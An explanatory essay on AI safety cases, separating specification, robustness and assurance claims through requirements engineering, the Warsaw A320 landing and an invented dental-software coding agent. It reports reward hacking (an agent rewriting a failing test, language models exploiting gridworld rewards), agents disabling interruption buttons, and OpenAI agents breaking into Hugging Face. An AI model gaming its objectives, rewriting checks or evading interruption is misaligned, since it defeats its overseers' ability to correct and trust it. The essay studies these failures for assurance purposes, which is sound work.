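# Specification, robustness and assurance claims in AI safety cases

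## What a safety case is and the three kinds of claim in it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have relied on safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the method has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer usually prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. In the usual process, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Readers of the case start by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

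A developer who calls a system "safe enough" is making three claims. The specification claim is that the rules for the system are the right ones. The robustness claim is that the system follows those rules when conditions vary. The assurance claim is that the evidence gives good grounds for believing the other two. Evidence for one claim is often no evidence for another, so readers need to know which claim a test result bears on to judge what the result is worth.

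### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from a company that makes software for writing safety cases, gives as examples "Unit testing is complete" and the statement that a system is adequately safe while it shuts down. The first is about completed work, while the second is about whether the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues require the top claim of a safety case to be about outcomes, like the second example. "We tested with the best available methods" can be a supporting claim lower in the case, but it cannot replace "the risk is acceptable" at the top.

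Evidence is the material that the claims rest on, such as test reports, design documents and records of what outside experts found when they attacked the system. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to claims and smaller claims to larger ones. Context sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as the system version, users and safeguards. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case for a frontier model, the context includes an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a set amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, a new case is needed.

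The risk analysis that precedes the argument uses two more terms, hazard and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety engineers first identify the hazards, then assess and control the risk from each, and decide what level of risk they will accept. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if, in any year, the system has a chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

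Nobody can observe a rate like that directly, because it would take millions of years of operation. The developer has to reach the figure through smaller claims that people can check, and the sketch does this with an "inability argument". Experts decide which capabilities a model would need in order to cause a catastrophe, evaluators test for those capabilities, and the developer argues that a model without them cannot cause one even if it tries. Any of these steps might be wrong. For example, the experts may have listed the wrong capabilities, or the tests may have missed one that the model has.

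Diagrams help a reader find such steps. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) names two graphical notations as the most widely used. Researchers at the University of York created the first, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s. It draws the argument as a branching diagram in which rectangles hold claims, circles cite evidence and arrows show what supports what. The second, Adelard's Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), is simpler. An author links these three elements and may leave out the argument where the step is obvious.

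A worked example in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) shows why the diagram is useful. An author argues that a control system is safe by arguing that each identified hazard is dealt with. An oval beside that step, marked "A" for assumption, reads "All credible hazards have been identified." In this notation, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. If someone overlooked a hazard, the case fails even if everything beneath the assumption is sound. The author also assigns one reliability grade to the main protection system and a lower one to its backup. According to the standard, a reader could reasonably ask whether those grades suit the hazards. Proof that the engineers built each part to its grade would not answer that question.

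SCSC also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that the argument is true. In the standard, safety cases and security cases are both kinds of assurance case, which is a reasoned argument that a system will work as intended in its setting.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry was the first in the country to use safety cases formally, in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Before that, in energy, petrochemicals and transport, showing that a plant was safe had mostly meant showing that it followed the design rules. A series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s discredited that approach. Critics said that a company could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might hurt people. Safety cases made companies responsible for working this out. They are now also used in defence, aerospace, software and self-driving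 vehicles. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but that few empirical studies have tested whether they do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research topic in 2024. It reasoned that capability tests were enough to show that existing models were too weak to pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, but that stronger models would need a different kind of argument, which nobody had written yet. It applied the idea to training as well as deployment. AISI's *Safety Cases* lists publications from December 2024 to June 2025. The first is a template for arguing that a model cannot mount serious cyberattacks, and the last is an example about safeguards against misuse. Sketches based on controlling an untrusted model and on training by debate came between them.

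Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies. OpenAI followed after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a post of 29 September 2026, quoted in the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company listed them among the processes it had introduced. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-case tradition, doubt that frontier developers have yet adopted the parts that made it work.

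### Where the three-way division comes from

AI researchers were sorting safety problems into kinds before any of them wrote a safety case. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) groups the problems under four headings: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security (manipulation by outsiders) and control (whether people can still fix a system that they built wrong).

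DeepMind's researchers made a sharper cut the next year. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test environments for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. Each environment had two scoring rules. The agent received its reward from the first, the reward function *R*. The researchers kept the second, the performance function *R\**, hidden from the agent, and wrote it to capture what they really wanted, safety included. They then defined two kinds of problem:

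- if *R* = *R\**, the problem is one of robustness;
- if *R* ≠ *R\**, the problem is one of specification.

When *R* and *R\** agree and the agent still does badly, the written objective is not at fault. When they differ, an agent can score perfectly on *R* and very badly on *R\**. The experimenters can compare the two functions because they wrote both. For a real system, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, *R\** exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and even the designer has no access to it. A developer therefore can't compare two formulas and has to argue that the written objective is good enough.

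Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added the third category, assurance, in 2018, in the opening post of DeepMind's safety research blog. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates the three categories with a robot vacuum cleaner. A specification problem arises if its makers reward it for collecting dirt, since it may discover that it can puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt forever. A robustness problem arises if it meets a vase, which was absent from its training data, and breaks it. Assurance problems concern understanding and controlling the robot, including whether people can interpret what it has learned to do and switch it off safely. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University later built a series of introductory briefs around the same three categories.

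In 2017, Leike and colleagues classed the off switch as a specification problem because their reward function gave the agent a reason to disable it. The later scheme, as Ecoffet and colleagues present it, puts the switch under assurance. Both placements are defensible, since the headings sort research topics and a topic can fit under more than one. But a safety case is made of claims, and the off switch involves three: that a working switch would be enough to prevent the harm, that it works in all the conditions where someone might need it, and that the tests of it can be trusted. The meaning of "assurance" has also changed. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses it for interpretability alone, while *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses it for the whole process of checking a system. In a safety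 case, the word is most useful in a narrow sense, as a claim about evidence.

### Three questions

A specification is a statement of what the system itself must do. With that in hand, each claim answers a question.

1. **Specification claim.** If the system met its specification, would the identified hazards be acceptably controlled?
2. **Robustness claim.** Does the system meet its specification across the stated range of conditions?
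3. **Assurance claim.** Does the evidence justify the stated degree of confidence in the specification claim or the robustness claim?

Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the maker of the vacuum cleaner wants to argue that it will not break people's belongings.

The maker might choose the rule "never touch a free-standing object". A machine that obeyed it would knock over no vases, so the specification claim is true. But this machine fails to recognise vases of unfamiliar shapes, so the robustness claim is false. The maker's only evidence is a test in an empty room, so any claim that the test justifies confidence in the machine's robustness is also false.

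Suppose the rule is instead "never push an object with a force above five newtons", and the machine obeys it in every home, on any floor and in any light. The robustness claim is then true, but the specification claim is false because a slender vase topples at two newtons. The maker also ran all its tests on an older model with a different motor, so they provide little evidence about this machine.

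An assurance claim can be true when the specification and robustness claims are both false, and this case matters most for reading a safety case. Suppose the maker keeps the five-newton rule and tests everything properly. It measures the toppling force of a large random sample of household objects and finds none below five newtons. It then runs 3,000 independent trials in randomly chosen homes, sees no breach of the rule, and claims 95% confidence that the machine breaks the rule in fewer than one trial in 1,000. The evidence justifies that confidence, because if the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. But the true rate may still be slightly above one in 1,000 and the maker lucky, and the sample may have missed slender vases that topple below five newtons. The specification and robustness claims would then be false. The assurance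 claim would still be true, because it was about how much confidence the evidence justified, and 95% confidence allows for being wrong.

If the specification and robustness claims are both true, and the stated conditions include those the system will actually meet, the identified hazards are under acceptable control. Neither claim is enough alone. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through software tools, notes that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient, and that a safe specification can still fail in operation when observations are noisy, tools break or conditions drift. The assurance claim does not make the system safer. It gives someone a reason to act on the other claims, and a regulator without that reason should refuse even a system that is in fact safe.

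### A coding agent at a software firm

In this invented example, a firm of 300 people sells appointment-booking software to dental practices, and its database holds patients' names, contact details and visit histories. The firm wants to use a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. An engineer assigns it a ticket, a short written description of a fault or a wanted feature. The agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and submits the result for an engineer to approve.

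To do this work, the agent has access to the code and a test database. The database contains a copy of real customer records because some faults appear only with real data. The agent can reach the internet to download software packages and read documentation. It can also comment on tickets, some of which contain text that customers sent in.

The hazard is that customer records leave the firm. The requirement, the condition that people want to hold in the world, is that no customer record reaches anyone outside the firm without authorisation. Under the engineers' draft specification, the agent must not send the contents of the customer database to any address outside the company network. They want the agent to meet this specification on every ticket that staff assign over the next six months, with its current model and tools. Their evidence is that the agent worked through 600 trial tickets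 in a sealed copy of the firm's systems without sending a record out.

The top-level claim in the firm's safety case is that the agent is safe enough to use on this work. To support it, the engineers have to defend three further claims. The specification claim is that an agent that obeyed the drafted rule would keep the risk of records leaving acceptably low. The robustness claim is that this agent will obey the rule on six months of real tickets. The assurance claim is that the 600 trials and any other evidence they gather justify the confidence they state in each of the other claims.

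## Whether the specification is the right one

The engineers at the dental-software firm could prove that their coding agent obeys its rule on every ticket and still not know whether obeying it keeps patients' records inside the firm. The rule covers only the agent's behaviour, so they would also need to show that this behaviour prevents the hazard in the world. Software engineers worked out how to make this kind of argument in the 1990s, using lifts, turnstiles and aircraft as examples.

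### Requirement, domain knowledge and specification

The standard model comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who were trying to apply mathematical methods to software requirements. Zave recalls that they felt they couldn't write meaningful specifications until they had settled more basic questions, such as what it means to refine a requirement. Their 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, uses domain knowledge, *K*, to link the requirement, *R*, which is about the world, to the specification, *S*, which is about the system. *K* is made up of domain assumptions, the things people take to be true of the world regardless of the system.

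*R* and *S* express wishes and *K* states supposed facts, as University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from the paper, makes clear. The three should fit together like this:

*S*, *K* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts *S* and *K* can deduce *R*. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) says they must be able to do so without knowing anything else about the world. If a reader needs another fact to follow the argument, that fact belongs in *K*, where somebody can check it.

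*K* is necessary because people usually want things that a system can neither sense nor control directly. In Jackson's example, lift passengers want the car to stop at their floor, but the control software can only switch a motor and read some sensors. It succeeds by relying on three facts about the lift: the car rises when the motor runs, a sensor turns on as the car nears the floor, and the car coasts another eight inches after the motor stops.

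*A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), gives the example of a level crossing. *R* is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. *S* is that the gate starts to come down when an approaching train is 200 metres away. *K* is that the gate takes ten seconds to close and that no train covers 200 metres in that time, so every train travels at less than 20 metres per second. *R* follows from *S* and *K*, but the argument can still fail in three ways.

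**The specification is too weak.** Suppose everyone knows that trains on this line travel at 30 metres per second. A train then arrives in under seven seconds, while the gate is still moving, so the engineers have to trigger the gate while the train is still more than 300 metres away.

**The domain knowledge is false.** The engineers believe the 20-metre limit still applies, but the railway has raised it. Their deduction is valid and the gate satisfies *S*, but it acts too late.

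**The requirement omits a hazard.** The gate could close in time but trap a car on the track. Godfrey and colleagues raise this possibility, but *R* does not cover it.

The slides also list three repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. Only the first changes the machine. Weakening the requirement completes the deduction, but the safety case then guarantees less. Adding an assumption about the domain completes it even if the assumption is false, so a reviewer who finds a new assumption in a late draft of a safety case should ask what makes it true.

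### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. Textbooks on requirements often use the accident as an example, but the official investigation gives a more complicated account.

An airliner on the ground slows down using wheel brakes, thrust reversers (which direct the engines' thrust forwards) and spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift). Reverse thrust in the air is very dangerous, so the A320's designers locked the reversers until the aircraft had landed. According to Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on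 each gear. The spoilers required either the same condition or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

Pilots who landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the pilots tried to brake and selected reverse thrust, but neither had any effect. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

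*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a chapter for students, gives the textbook version, in which the reversers depend on sensors that pulse when the wheels turn. The false assumption in this version is that the wheels turn whenever an aircraft is moving on the runway, because wheels can slide over standing water without turning. The aircraft did slide on water at Warsaw, which lengthened its stop, but its reversers depended only on the shock absorbers, so a different assumption failed.

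Suppose the designers required the reversers to be available on the runway and locked in the air, and specified that they unlock when both shock absorbers compressed. This specification meets the requirement only if compressed shock absorbers mean the aircraft is on the ground, and if an aircraft on the ground soon has its weight on both legs. The first assumption was true at Warsaw, but the second was false for nine seconds because the aircraft was leaning and still fast enough for its wings to carry much of its weight.

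The accident also fits the other two kinds of failure. If the designers required only that the reversers never deploy in flight, the aircraft met that requirement throughout, and the fault lay in the requirement, which omitted the hazard of being unable to brake after landing. If they knew that one leg might touch down long before the other, their specification was too weak, since it gave the crew no way to override the lock. The Commission recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override. An override would bring back some of the danger the lock was meant to prevent, so strengthening a specification against one hazard can weaken it against another. Which description is right depends on what the designers assumed, which they have to record in a safety case.

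The specification was only part of the problem, and a secondary part in the official account. The Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, above all to continue the landing with a tailwind well over the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and said that design features had also affected what the crew did. Its figures suggest that the lock mattered a good deal. The aircraft was about 310 metres short of the distance it needed to stop, and it had covered 755 metres between the first touch and the second. However, earlier braking would have started from a higher speed, so the two distances are not directly comparable.

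### How often the specification is at fault

Jackson separates accidents caused by programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, from accidents in which the software satisfies its specification and disaster still follows. Britain's Health and Safety Executive produced the best-known estimate of how common the second kind is. In *Out of Control* (second edition, 2003), it examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and attributed 44% of them primarily to the specification. Design and implementation accounted for 15%, and the rest arose during installation, operation, maintenance or later changes.

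That is good evidence that specification errors are common, but it does not give a rate that should be applied to AI. The sample is small and old, and it includes no systems that learn. The count also gives each incident a single primary cause. For example, on the Commission's account, the Warsaw accident would probably be counted under operation, although the braking logic contributed to it.

The car industry's standard ISO 21448 (2022) makes this distinction. It covers hazards that arise when no part of the vehicle has broken, and it divides the shortcomings behind them into insufficiency of specification and performance insufficiency. If the designers of an automatic braking system specified that it should brake for vehicles and pedestrians but never considered fallen cargo, the specification is insufficient. If the camera misses a pedestrian in low sun, the performance is insufficient.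 A better camera fixes only the second problem. In a safety case, the fallen cargo counts against the specification claim and the missed pedestrian against the robustness claim.

### Validation and verification

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the system serve the real need. Somebody also has to check that *S* and *K* entail *R*, and this check doesn't fit clearly under either definition. Easterbrook counts it as verification because it compares one written statement with others, while Godfrey and colleagues call it validation.

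The disagreement matters little as long as a safety case includes the check. The specification claim requires that *R* covers the identified hazards, that *K* is true, and that *R* follows from *S* and *K*. A computer could check the last of these if the statements were precise enough, but it could not establish the first two in the same way, because they depend on what the world is like and what people need from it. Easterbrook regards validation as subjective for this reason, and expects two competent people to disagree sometimes about whether an assumption holds.

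Whether a specification is the right one can also depend on the setting. A door lock that opens for a valid password keeps strangers out of a building only if staff remember their passwords and keep them secret. Easterbrook points out that this assumption may be reasonable in an office but hopeless in a care home where residents share passwords because they forget them. The lock meets its specification in both places. A developer who moves a system to a new setting therefore needs to check the assumptions in *K* again, even if the system hasn't changed.

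### The coding agent's rule

The firm's draft specification was that the agent must not send the contents of the customer database to any address outside the company network. When the engineers try to deduce the requirement from it, they run into a practical problem. Nothing that monitors the network can reliably recognise a patient's name after the agent has compressed the file or put the details in its own words. Jackson limits specifications to events that the system shares with the world around it, and the engineers follow him by writing a rule about connections:

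- *R*: no customer record leaves the firm without authorisation.
- *S*: the agent contacts only approved hosts, meaning computers on a list that the firm keeps.
- *K*: approved hosts forward nothing that the agent sends them to anyone outside the firm, and the agent has no way to send anything out except through a host.

The list contains the code store, the test database, the ticket system and an in-house copy of the software packages and documentation that the agent needs. *R* follows from *S* and *K*. The engineers can also enforce *S* with a network filter, so *S* looks much safer than the draft.

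But the ticket system e-mails every new comment to the customer who raised the ticket. A receptionist at one practice reports that reminders are going to the wrong people. The agent finds the fault and posts a comment explaining it, which includes three database rows about another practice's patients as an example. The ticket system then e-mails the comment to the receptionist. Although the agent met its specification by contacting only approved hosts, three patient records were sent outside the firm.

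The 600 trials could not have revealed this, because the sealed copy of the firm's systems sends no e-mail. More trials of the same kind would not help either. Since *R* follows from *S* and *K*, *R* can fail only if at least one of them fails, so for any ticket:

P(*R* fails) ≤ P(*S* fails) + P(*K* fails)

If the agent breaks *S* on one ticket in 10,000, and the ticket system forwards some of the agent's text on one ticket in 200, the engineers can promise only that a record leaves on no more than 0.51% of tickets. An agent that never broke *S* would lower that limit to 0.50%.

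To find the fault in advance, the engineers have to challenge their own assumptions. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes how to do this by negating an assumption and looking for conditions that would make the negation true. His example is a car whose handbrake releases when the engine speeds up, because the designers assume that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. The negation is that the engine speeds up when nobody is pressing the accelerator. The air conditioning can cause that, and on hot days it often will. For the firm, the negated assumption is that an approved host does forward something. An engineer who checks which hosts on the list send e-mail, publish files or admit outside contractors will quickly find the ticket system.

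van Lamsweerde also separates assumptions that rest on natural laws from expectations about what people will do. The firm could make *K* true by switching off the e-mails, but *K* would then include the expectation that nobody switches them on again, so somebody has to be responsible for checking. *K* also has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running, as Jackson points out. Before the agent arrived, engineers wrote the comments and knew better than to paste in patients' details. The e-mails were harmless then, and the agent's arrival made them dangerous.

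The engineers could strengthen *S* instead, so that the agent can post only comments that customers never see. They could also fill the test database with invented patients, but they would then miss faults that appear only with real data. None of these measures addresses a hazard that *R* omits. For example, the agent could introduce a bug that scrambles the appointments of 40 practices without letting any records out.

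### Systems that learn their behaviour

In a conventional project, engineers write *S* and a programmer writes code to satisfy it. Godfrey and colleagues point out that *R* and *K* are always approximate, because they describe the real world, and that *S* also becomes informal for learned systems. A language model's developers choose a reward for training rather than writing its behaviour line by line, its users add instructions, and people find out what the model does only afterwards.

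Three goals can differ from one another: what people intend, what they write down in the reward and the instructions, and what the system's behaviour reveals. The DeepMind post that added assurance to the earlier two categories called these the ideal, design and revealed specifications. Alexander (2018) passed on the terms "ideal" and "revealed" in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, and remarked that the gap between them is not peculiar to machine learning, which only provides new ways to produce it.

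Suppose the firm wants the agent to repair the reminder system but instructs it only to make a failing test pass, and the agent rewrites the test. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The agent followed the instruction, but the instruction did not capture what the firm wanted, so the failure counts against the specification claim. If the instructions had also forbidden changes to the tests, the same act would have violated the specification and counted against the robustness claim. Someone who sees the rewritten test therefore also has to read the agent's instructions to tell which claim failed. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one elsewhere, also counts against the robustness claim.

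The engineers on Alexander's mailing list discussed a collection of AI systems that had found loopholes in their tasks. One of them, Dariusz Walter, observed that the systems seemed to have exposed gaps in the rules without breaking any explicit rule. Another, Matthew Squair, recalled an older principle, which he attributed to Nancy Leveson's book *Safeware*, that safety should be judged against what people want because the specification can always be wrong.

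### Visible reward and hidden performance

In "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017), a hidden performance function represents the intended goal, so researchers can measure how far an agent falls short of that goal while collecting the visible reward.

In one of these small grids, the agent has to walk down a corridor where an interruption tile stops it half the time. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. An agent that maximizes reward presses the button, but the researchers want one that leaves it alone. In another grid, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. The reward function doesn't penalize this, but the performance function deducts ten points.

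Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent kinds of learning agent, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward well, but they did poorly on hidden performance in the specification problems. The researchers expected this, because nothing in either agent could have led it to the hidden goal. They concede that the test may look unfair, but argue that designers of real systems will make the same kind of omission.

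In June 2026 a new study brought the test to language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text and gave them to four models, with 100 episodes per model on each grid. The prompts contained the grid, the model's place in it and the available moves, and left out the objective and the reward. These are the scores of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on four of the grids:

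| Grid | Type of problem | Visible reward | Hidden performance | Approximate best hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | Specification | 13.26 | 3.41 | 15 |
| Absent Supervisor | Specification | 28.09 | 13.39 | 40 |
| Distributional Shift | Robustness | −34.12 | same as visible | 40 |
| Island Navigation | Robustness | 45.98 | same as visible | 45 |

In Tomato Watering, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that appear watered, and a bucket in the grid makes all of them appear so. An agent that never uses the bucket should get the same score on both measures, as the model Qwen3-235B-Instruct did, with 5.01 on each. GPT-5-mini's scores differed by nearly ten points, which is consistent with reward for tomatoes that only looked watered. In Distributional Shift, a grid with lava and a changed layout, there was no difference between the two measures to exploit. GPT-5-mini played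 badly, and in one episode it walked into the lava after misjudging where the safe gap was.

The gap in these untrained runs is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks, because nobody had told the models what to aim for. Çağatan and Zhao tested this on Boat Race, a grid where the agent should complete laps but can earn reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 48.42 without that instruction, and they conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem. But the 31-point gain from stating the goal suggests that unclear instructions were a large part of the problem, at least for Qwen3-235B-Instruct.

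The training experiments give stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden measure, and showed no such gap. Afterwards, the larger ones scored about 22 on Boat Race's visible reward and close to zero on its hidden measure, because they had settled into stepping back and forth. Prompts that encouraged exploration and a training method that gave credit step by step did not fix this in the grids where the researchers tried them. But the same training worked well at every model size on Distributional Shift.

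Training on the written objective can therefore repair a robustness failure and make a specification failure worse. It does not always repair robustness failures, though. In Island Navigation, another robustness problem, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, because this ended the episode sooner and lost them fewer points than wandering about. The test environments are also toy grids, and Çağatan and Zhao leave it to later work to show that the results carry over to coding agents.

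One good score in the study came from a misunderstanding. On the grid with the interruption tile, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 41.27 for hidden performance, about the best possible, so by that measure it was safely interruptible. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect and walked straight onto it. When the interruption stopped it, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". It had left the button alone without understanding that people might want to stop it, and a model that read the grid correctly might have behaved differently.

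People also write the hidden performance function, so it can be wrong like any other specification. Leike and colleagues described theirs as an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility. A developer who checks a reward against a more careful measure of safety still has to argue that the measure captures what people want.

### Whether anyone can specify enough

An obvious objection to the specification claim is that nobody can write down everything that people want. Easterbrook tells students that every specification is imperfect and that some requirements will always be missing. Çağatan and Zhao make a similar point about AI, where there are too many possible safe actions to list. Engineers cannot list every assumption either. Easterbrook suggests that even after they fix the error that the Warsaw accident exposed, they might worry about mice that stow away in the wheel compartments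 and run on the wheels in flight.

The specification claim covers only the identified hazards. The objection would defeat a broader claim that the system does everything people could want. To argue that its customers' records will stay inside the building, the firm needs a list of the ways they could get out and a reason to believe that each one is blocked. It does not need a theory of what its customers value. As for the mice, Easterbrook advises assessing the risk of each circumstance that would break an assumption and then deciding whether the specification should deal with it.

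This reply is right about the claim, but it depends heavily on the word "identified". A safety case can satisfy the claim with a short list of hazards, but the claim will then be nearly useless, even though it is true. Someone still has to argue that the list is good enough, which is harder for a general-purpose agent than for a braking system because the agent can do many more things. Training makes this harder still, because a system trained to maximise a reward is likely to find a gap in the specification that increases its reward, as the models in Boat Race did almost at once. A gap in an ordinary specification may do no harm for years, until the weather and a crosswind happen to expose it.

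Developers can reduce their dependence on the list by writing specifications that permit a few things and forbid the rest. The firm's list of approved hosts blocks every other destination, including those nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden hosts would miss. This restriction makes the agent less useful, since an agent that can reach four hosts will fail at tickets that need a fifth. Each time the engineers add a host, they also add an assumption about what it does with the data it receives.

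## Whether the system is robust when conditions change

The dental-software firm now has a rule that the agent contacts only approved hosts, and it has challenged the assumptions that connect this rule to patients' privacy. The engineers still have to show that the agent follows the rule. It did so on 600 trial tickets, but over the next six months it will encounter new tickets, software packages that change every week, and perhaps a customer who wants to see another practice's records.

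### Stating the conditions

A robustness claim relates a system, a specification and a set of conditions. "The agent is robust" mentions only the system, so nobody can check it. A condition is everything outside the agent that could affect what it does on one task, such as the wording of the ticket, the state of the code and whether a host is down. If *C* is the set of conditions that the claim covers, the claim can take either of two forms:

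- for every condition *c* in *C*, the system meets its specification in *c*;
- when conditions arise according to a stated distribution *D* over *C*, P(the system breaks its specification) ≤ *p*.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can handle a ticket well on one run and badly on the next. In the probabilistic form, *p* covers both this randomness and the variety of tickets. The universal form is much stricter because it requires that no possible run on any ticket in *C* break the specification. It implies the probabilistic form with *p* = 0 for any *D*. The reverse doesn't hold, since a system can have a tiny *p* and still fail every time on a particular rare ticket.

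Older definitions contain parts of this. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined robustness as "dependability with respect to external faults" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, and an external fault is a cause of trouble from outside the system. They also say a dependability specification should give the acceptable frequency of failures, the classes of faults and the environment of use, which together come close to *p*, *C* and *D*. But they count it as a failure when a system does exactly what its functional specification says, if that specification describes the intended function badly. A safety case has to separate these failures from others, because making the system meet its specification more reliably would not prevent them.

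The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". Taken literally, no system meets this definition, because the circumstances would include a fire in the server room. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from the same year, says "a variety of circumstances" instead, without specifying which ones. Both definitions also compare the system's performance only with its own performance in other circumstances, whereas a safety case needs to compare it with the specification. An agent that leaked records on a tenth of its tickets under all conditions would still be maintaining its level of performance.

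### Ordinary conditions, reliability and security

According to CSET, robustness guarantees that a system stays within safe limits "even in unfamiliar settings". That leaves correct behaviour in familiar settings without a name, so it may seem to need a fourth kind of claim alongside specification, robustness and assurance. The best argument for adding one is that failures in familiar and unfamiliar settings are different faults and need different repairs. An agent that mishandles routine tickets lacks ability, and a stronger model may be all the firm needs. If the agent handles routine tickets well but fails on an unusual one, a stronger model might fail on it too.

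These differences are in the conditions, though, and the claim has the same form in both cases. Ordinary conditions are one choice of *C*, so three kinds of claim are enough. The firm should still state the claim about ordinary tickets separately, with its own figure, because an overall rate can hide how badly the agent handles unusual tickets. If 99% of tickets are routine and never cause a violation, and the agent breaks the rule on 5% of the rest, its overall violation rate is only 0.05%.

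Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service". A reliability claim is usually a robustness claim about normal use over some period. The agent could therefore run for six months without a fault and then break its rule the first time somebody sends it a hostile ticket.

Security and robustness overlap but are not the same. The agent's response to a hostile ticket is a matter of both, but if a thief steals a laptop that holds the customer database, security has failed without the agent being involved. Avižienis and colleagues treat security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They also treat a security policy as a partial specification, and point out that after a breach the fault may lie in the system or in the policy. Calling the agent "secure" therefore makes both a specification claim and a robustness claim.

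### Random variation, distribution shift and adversaries

Conditions can vary at random while the mix of tickets stays the same. Individual tickets differ, but next month's are much like last month's, so *D* is fixed. In distribution shift, the mix itself changes without anyone intending harm, and *D* becomes a different distribution, *D*′. For example, the firm might sign up a chain of practices in Portugal, whose receptionists write in another language and whose records have another format. An adversary chooses conditions that will make the agent fail, after studying it if possible.

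Suppose the agent stays the same throughout and breaks its rule on every ticket of one kind and on no others. That kind makes up one ticket in 100,000 today, so the violation rate is 0.001%. Once the Portuguese practices join, it makes up one in 100, and the rate is 1%. An attacker who discovers the weakness sends only that kind, so the rate on the attacker's tickets is 100%.

Engineers can sometimes carry a result over from one mix to another. If no kind of ticket is more than *w* times as common under *D*′ as under *D*, then

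P(failure under *D*′) ≤ *w* × P(failure under *D*)

because each kind of ticket adds at most *w* times as much to the failure rate as before. This is useful for a mild shift, where *w* might be 2. In the example, the shift to the Portuguese practices has a *w* of at least 1,000. An attacker can send a ticket that has never occurred, and then no finite *w* will do.

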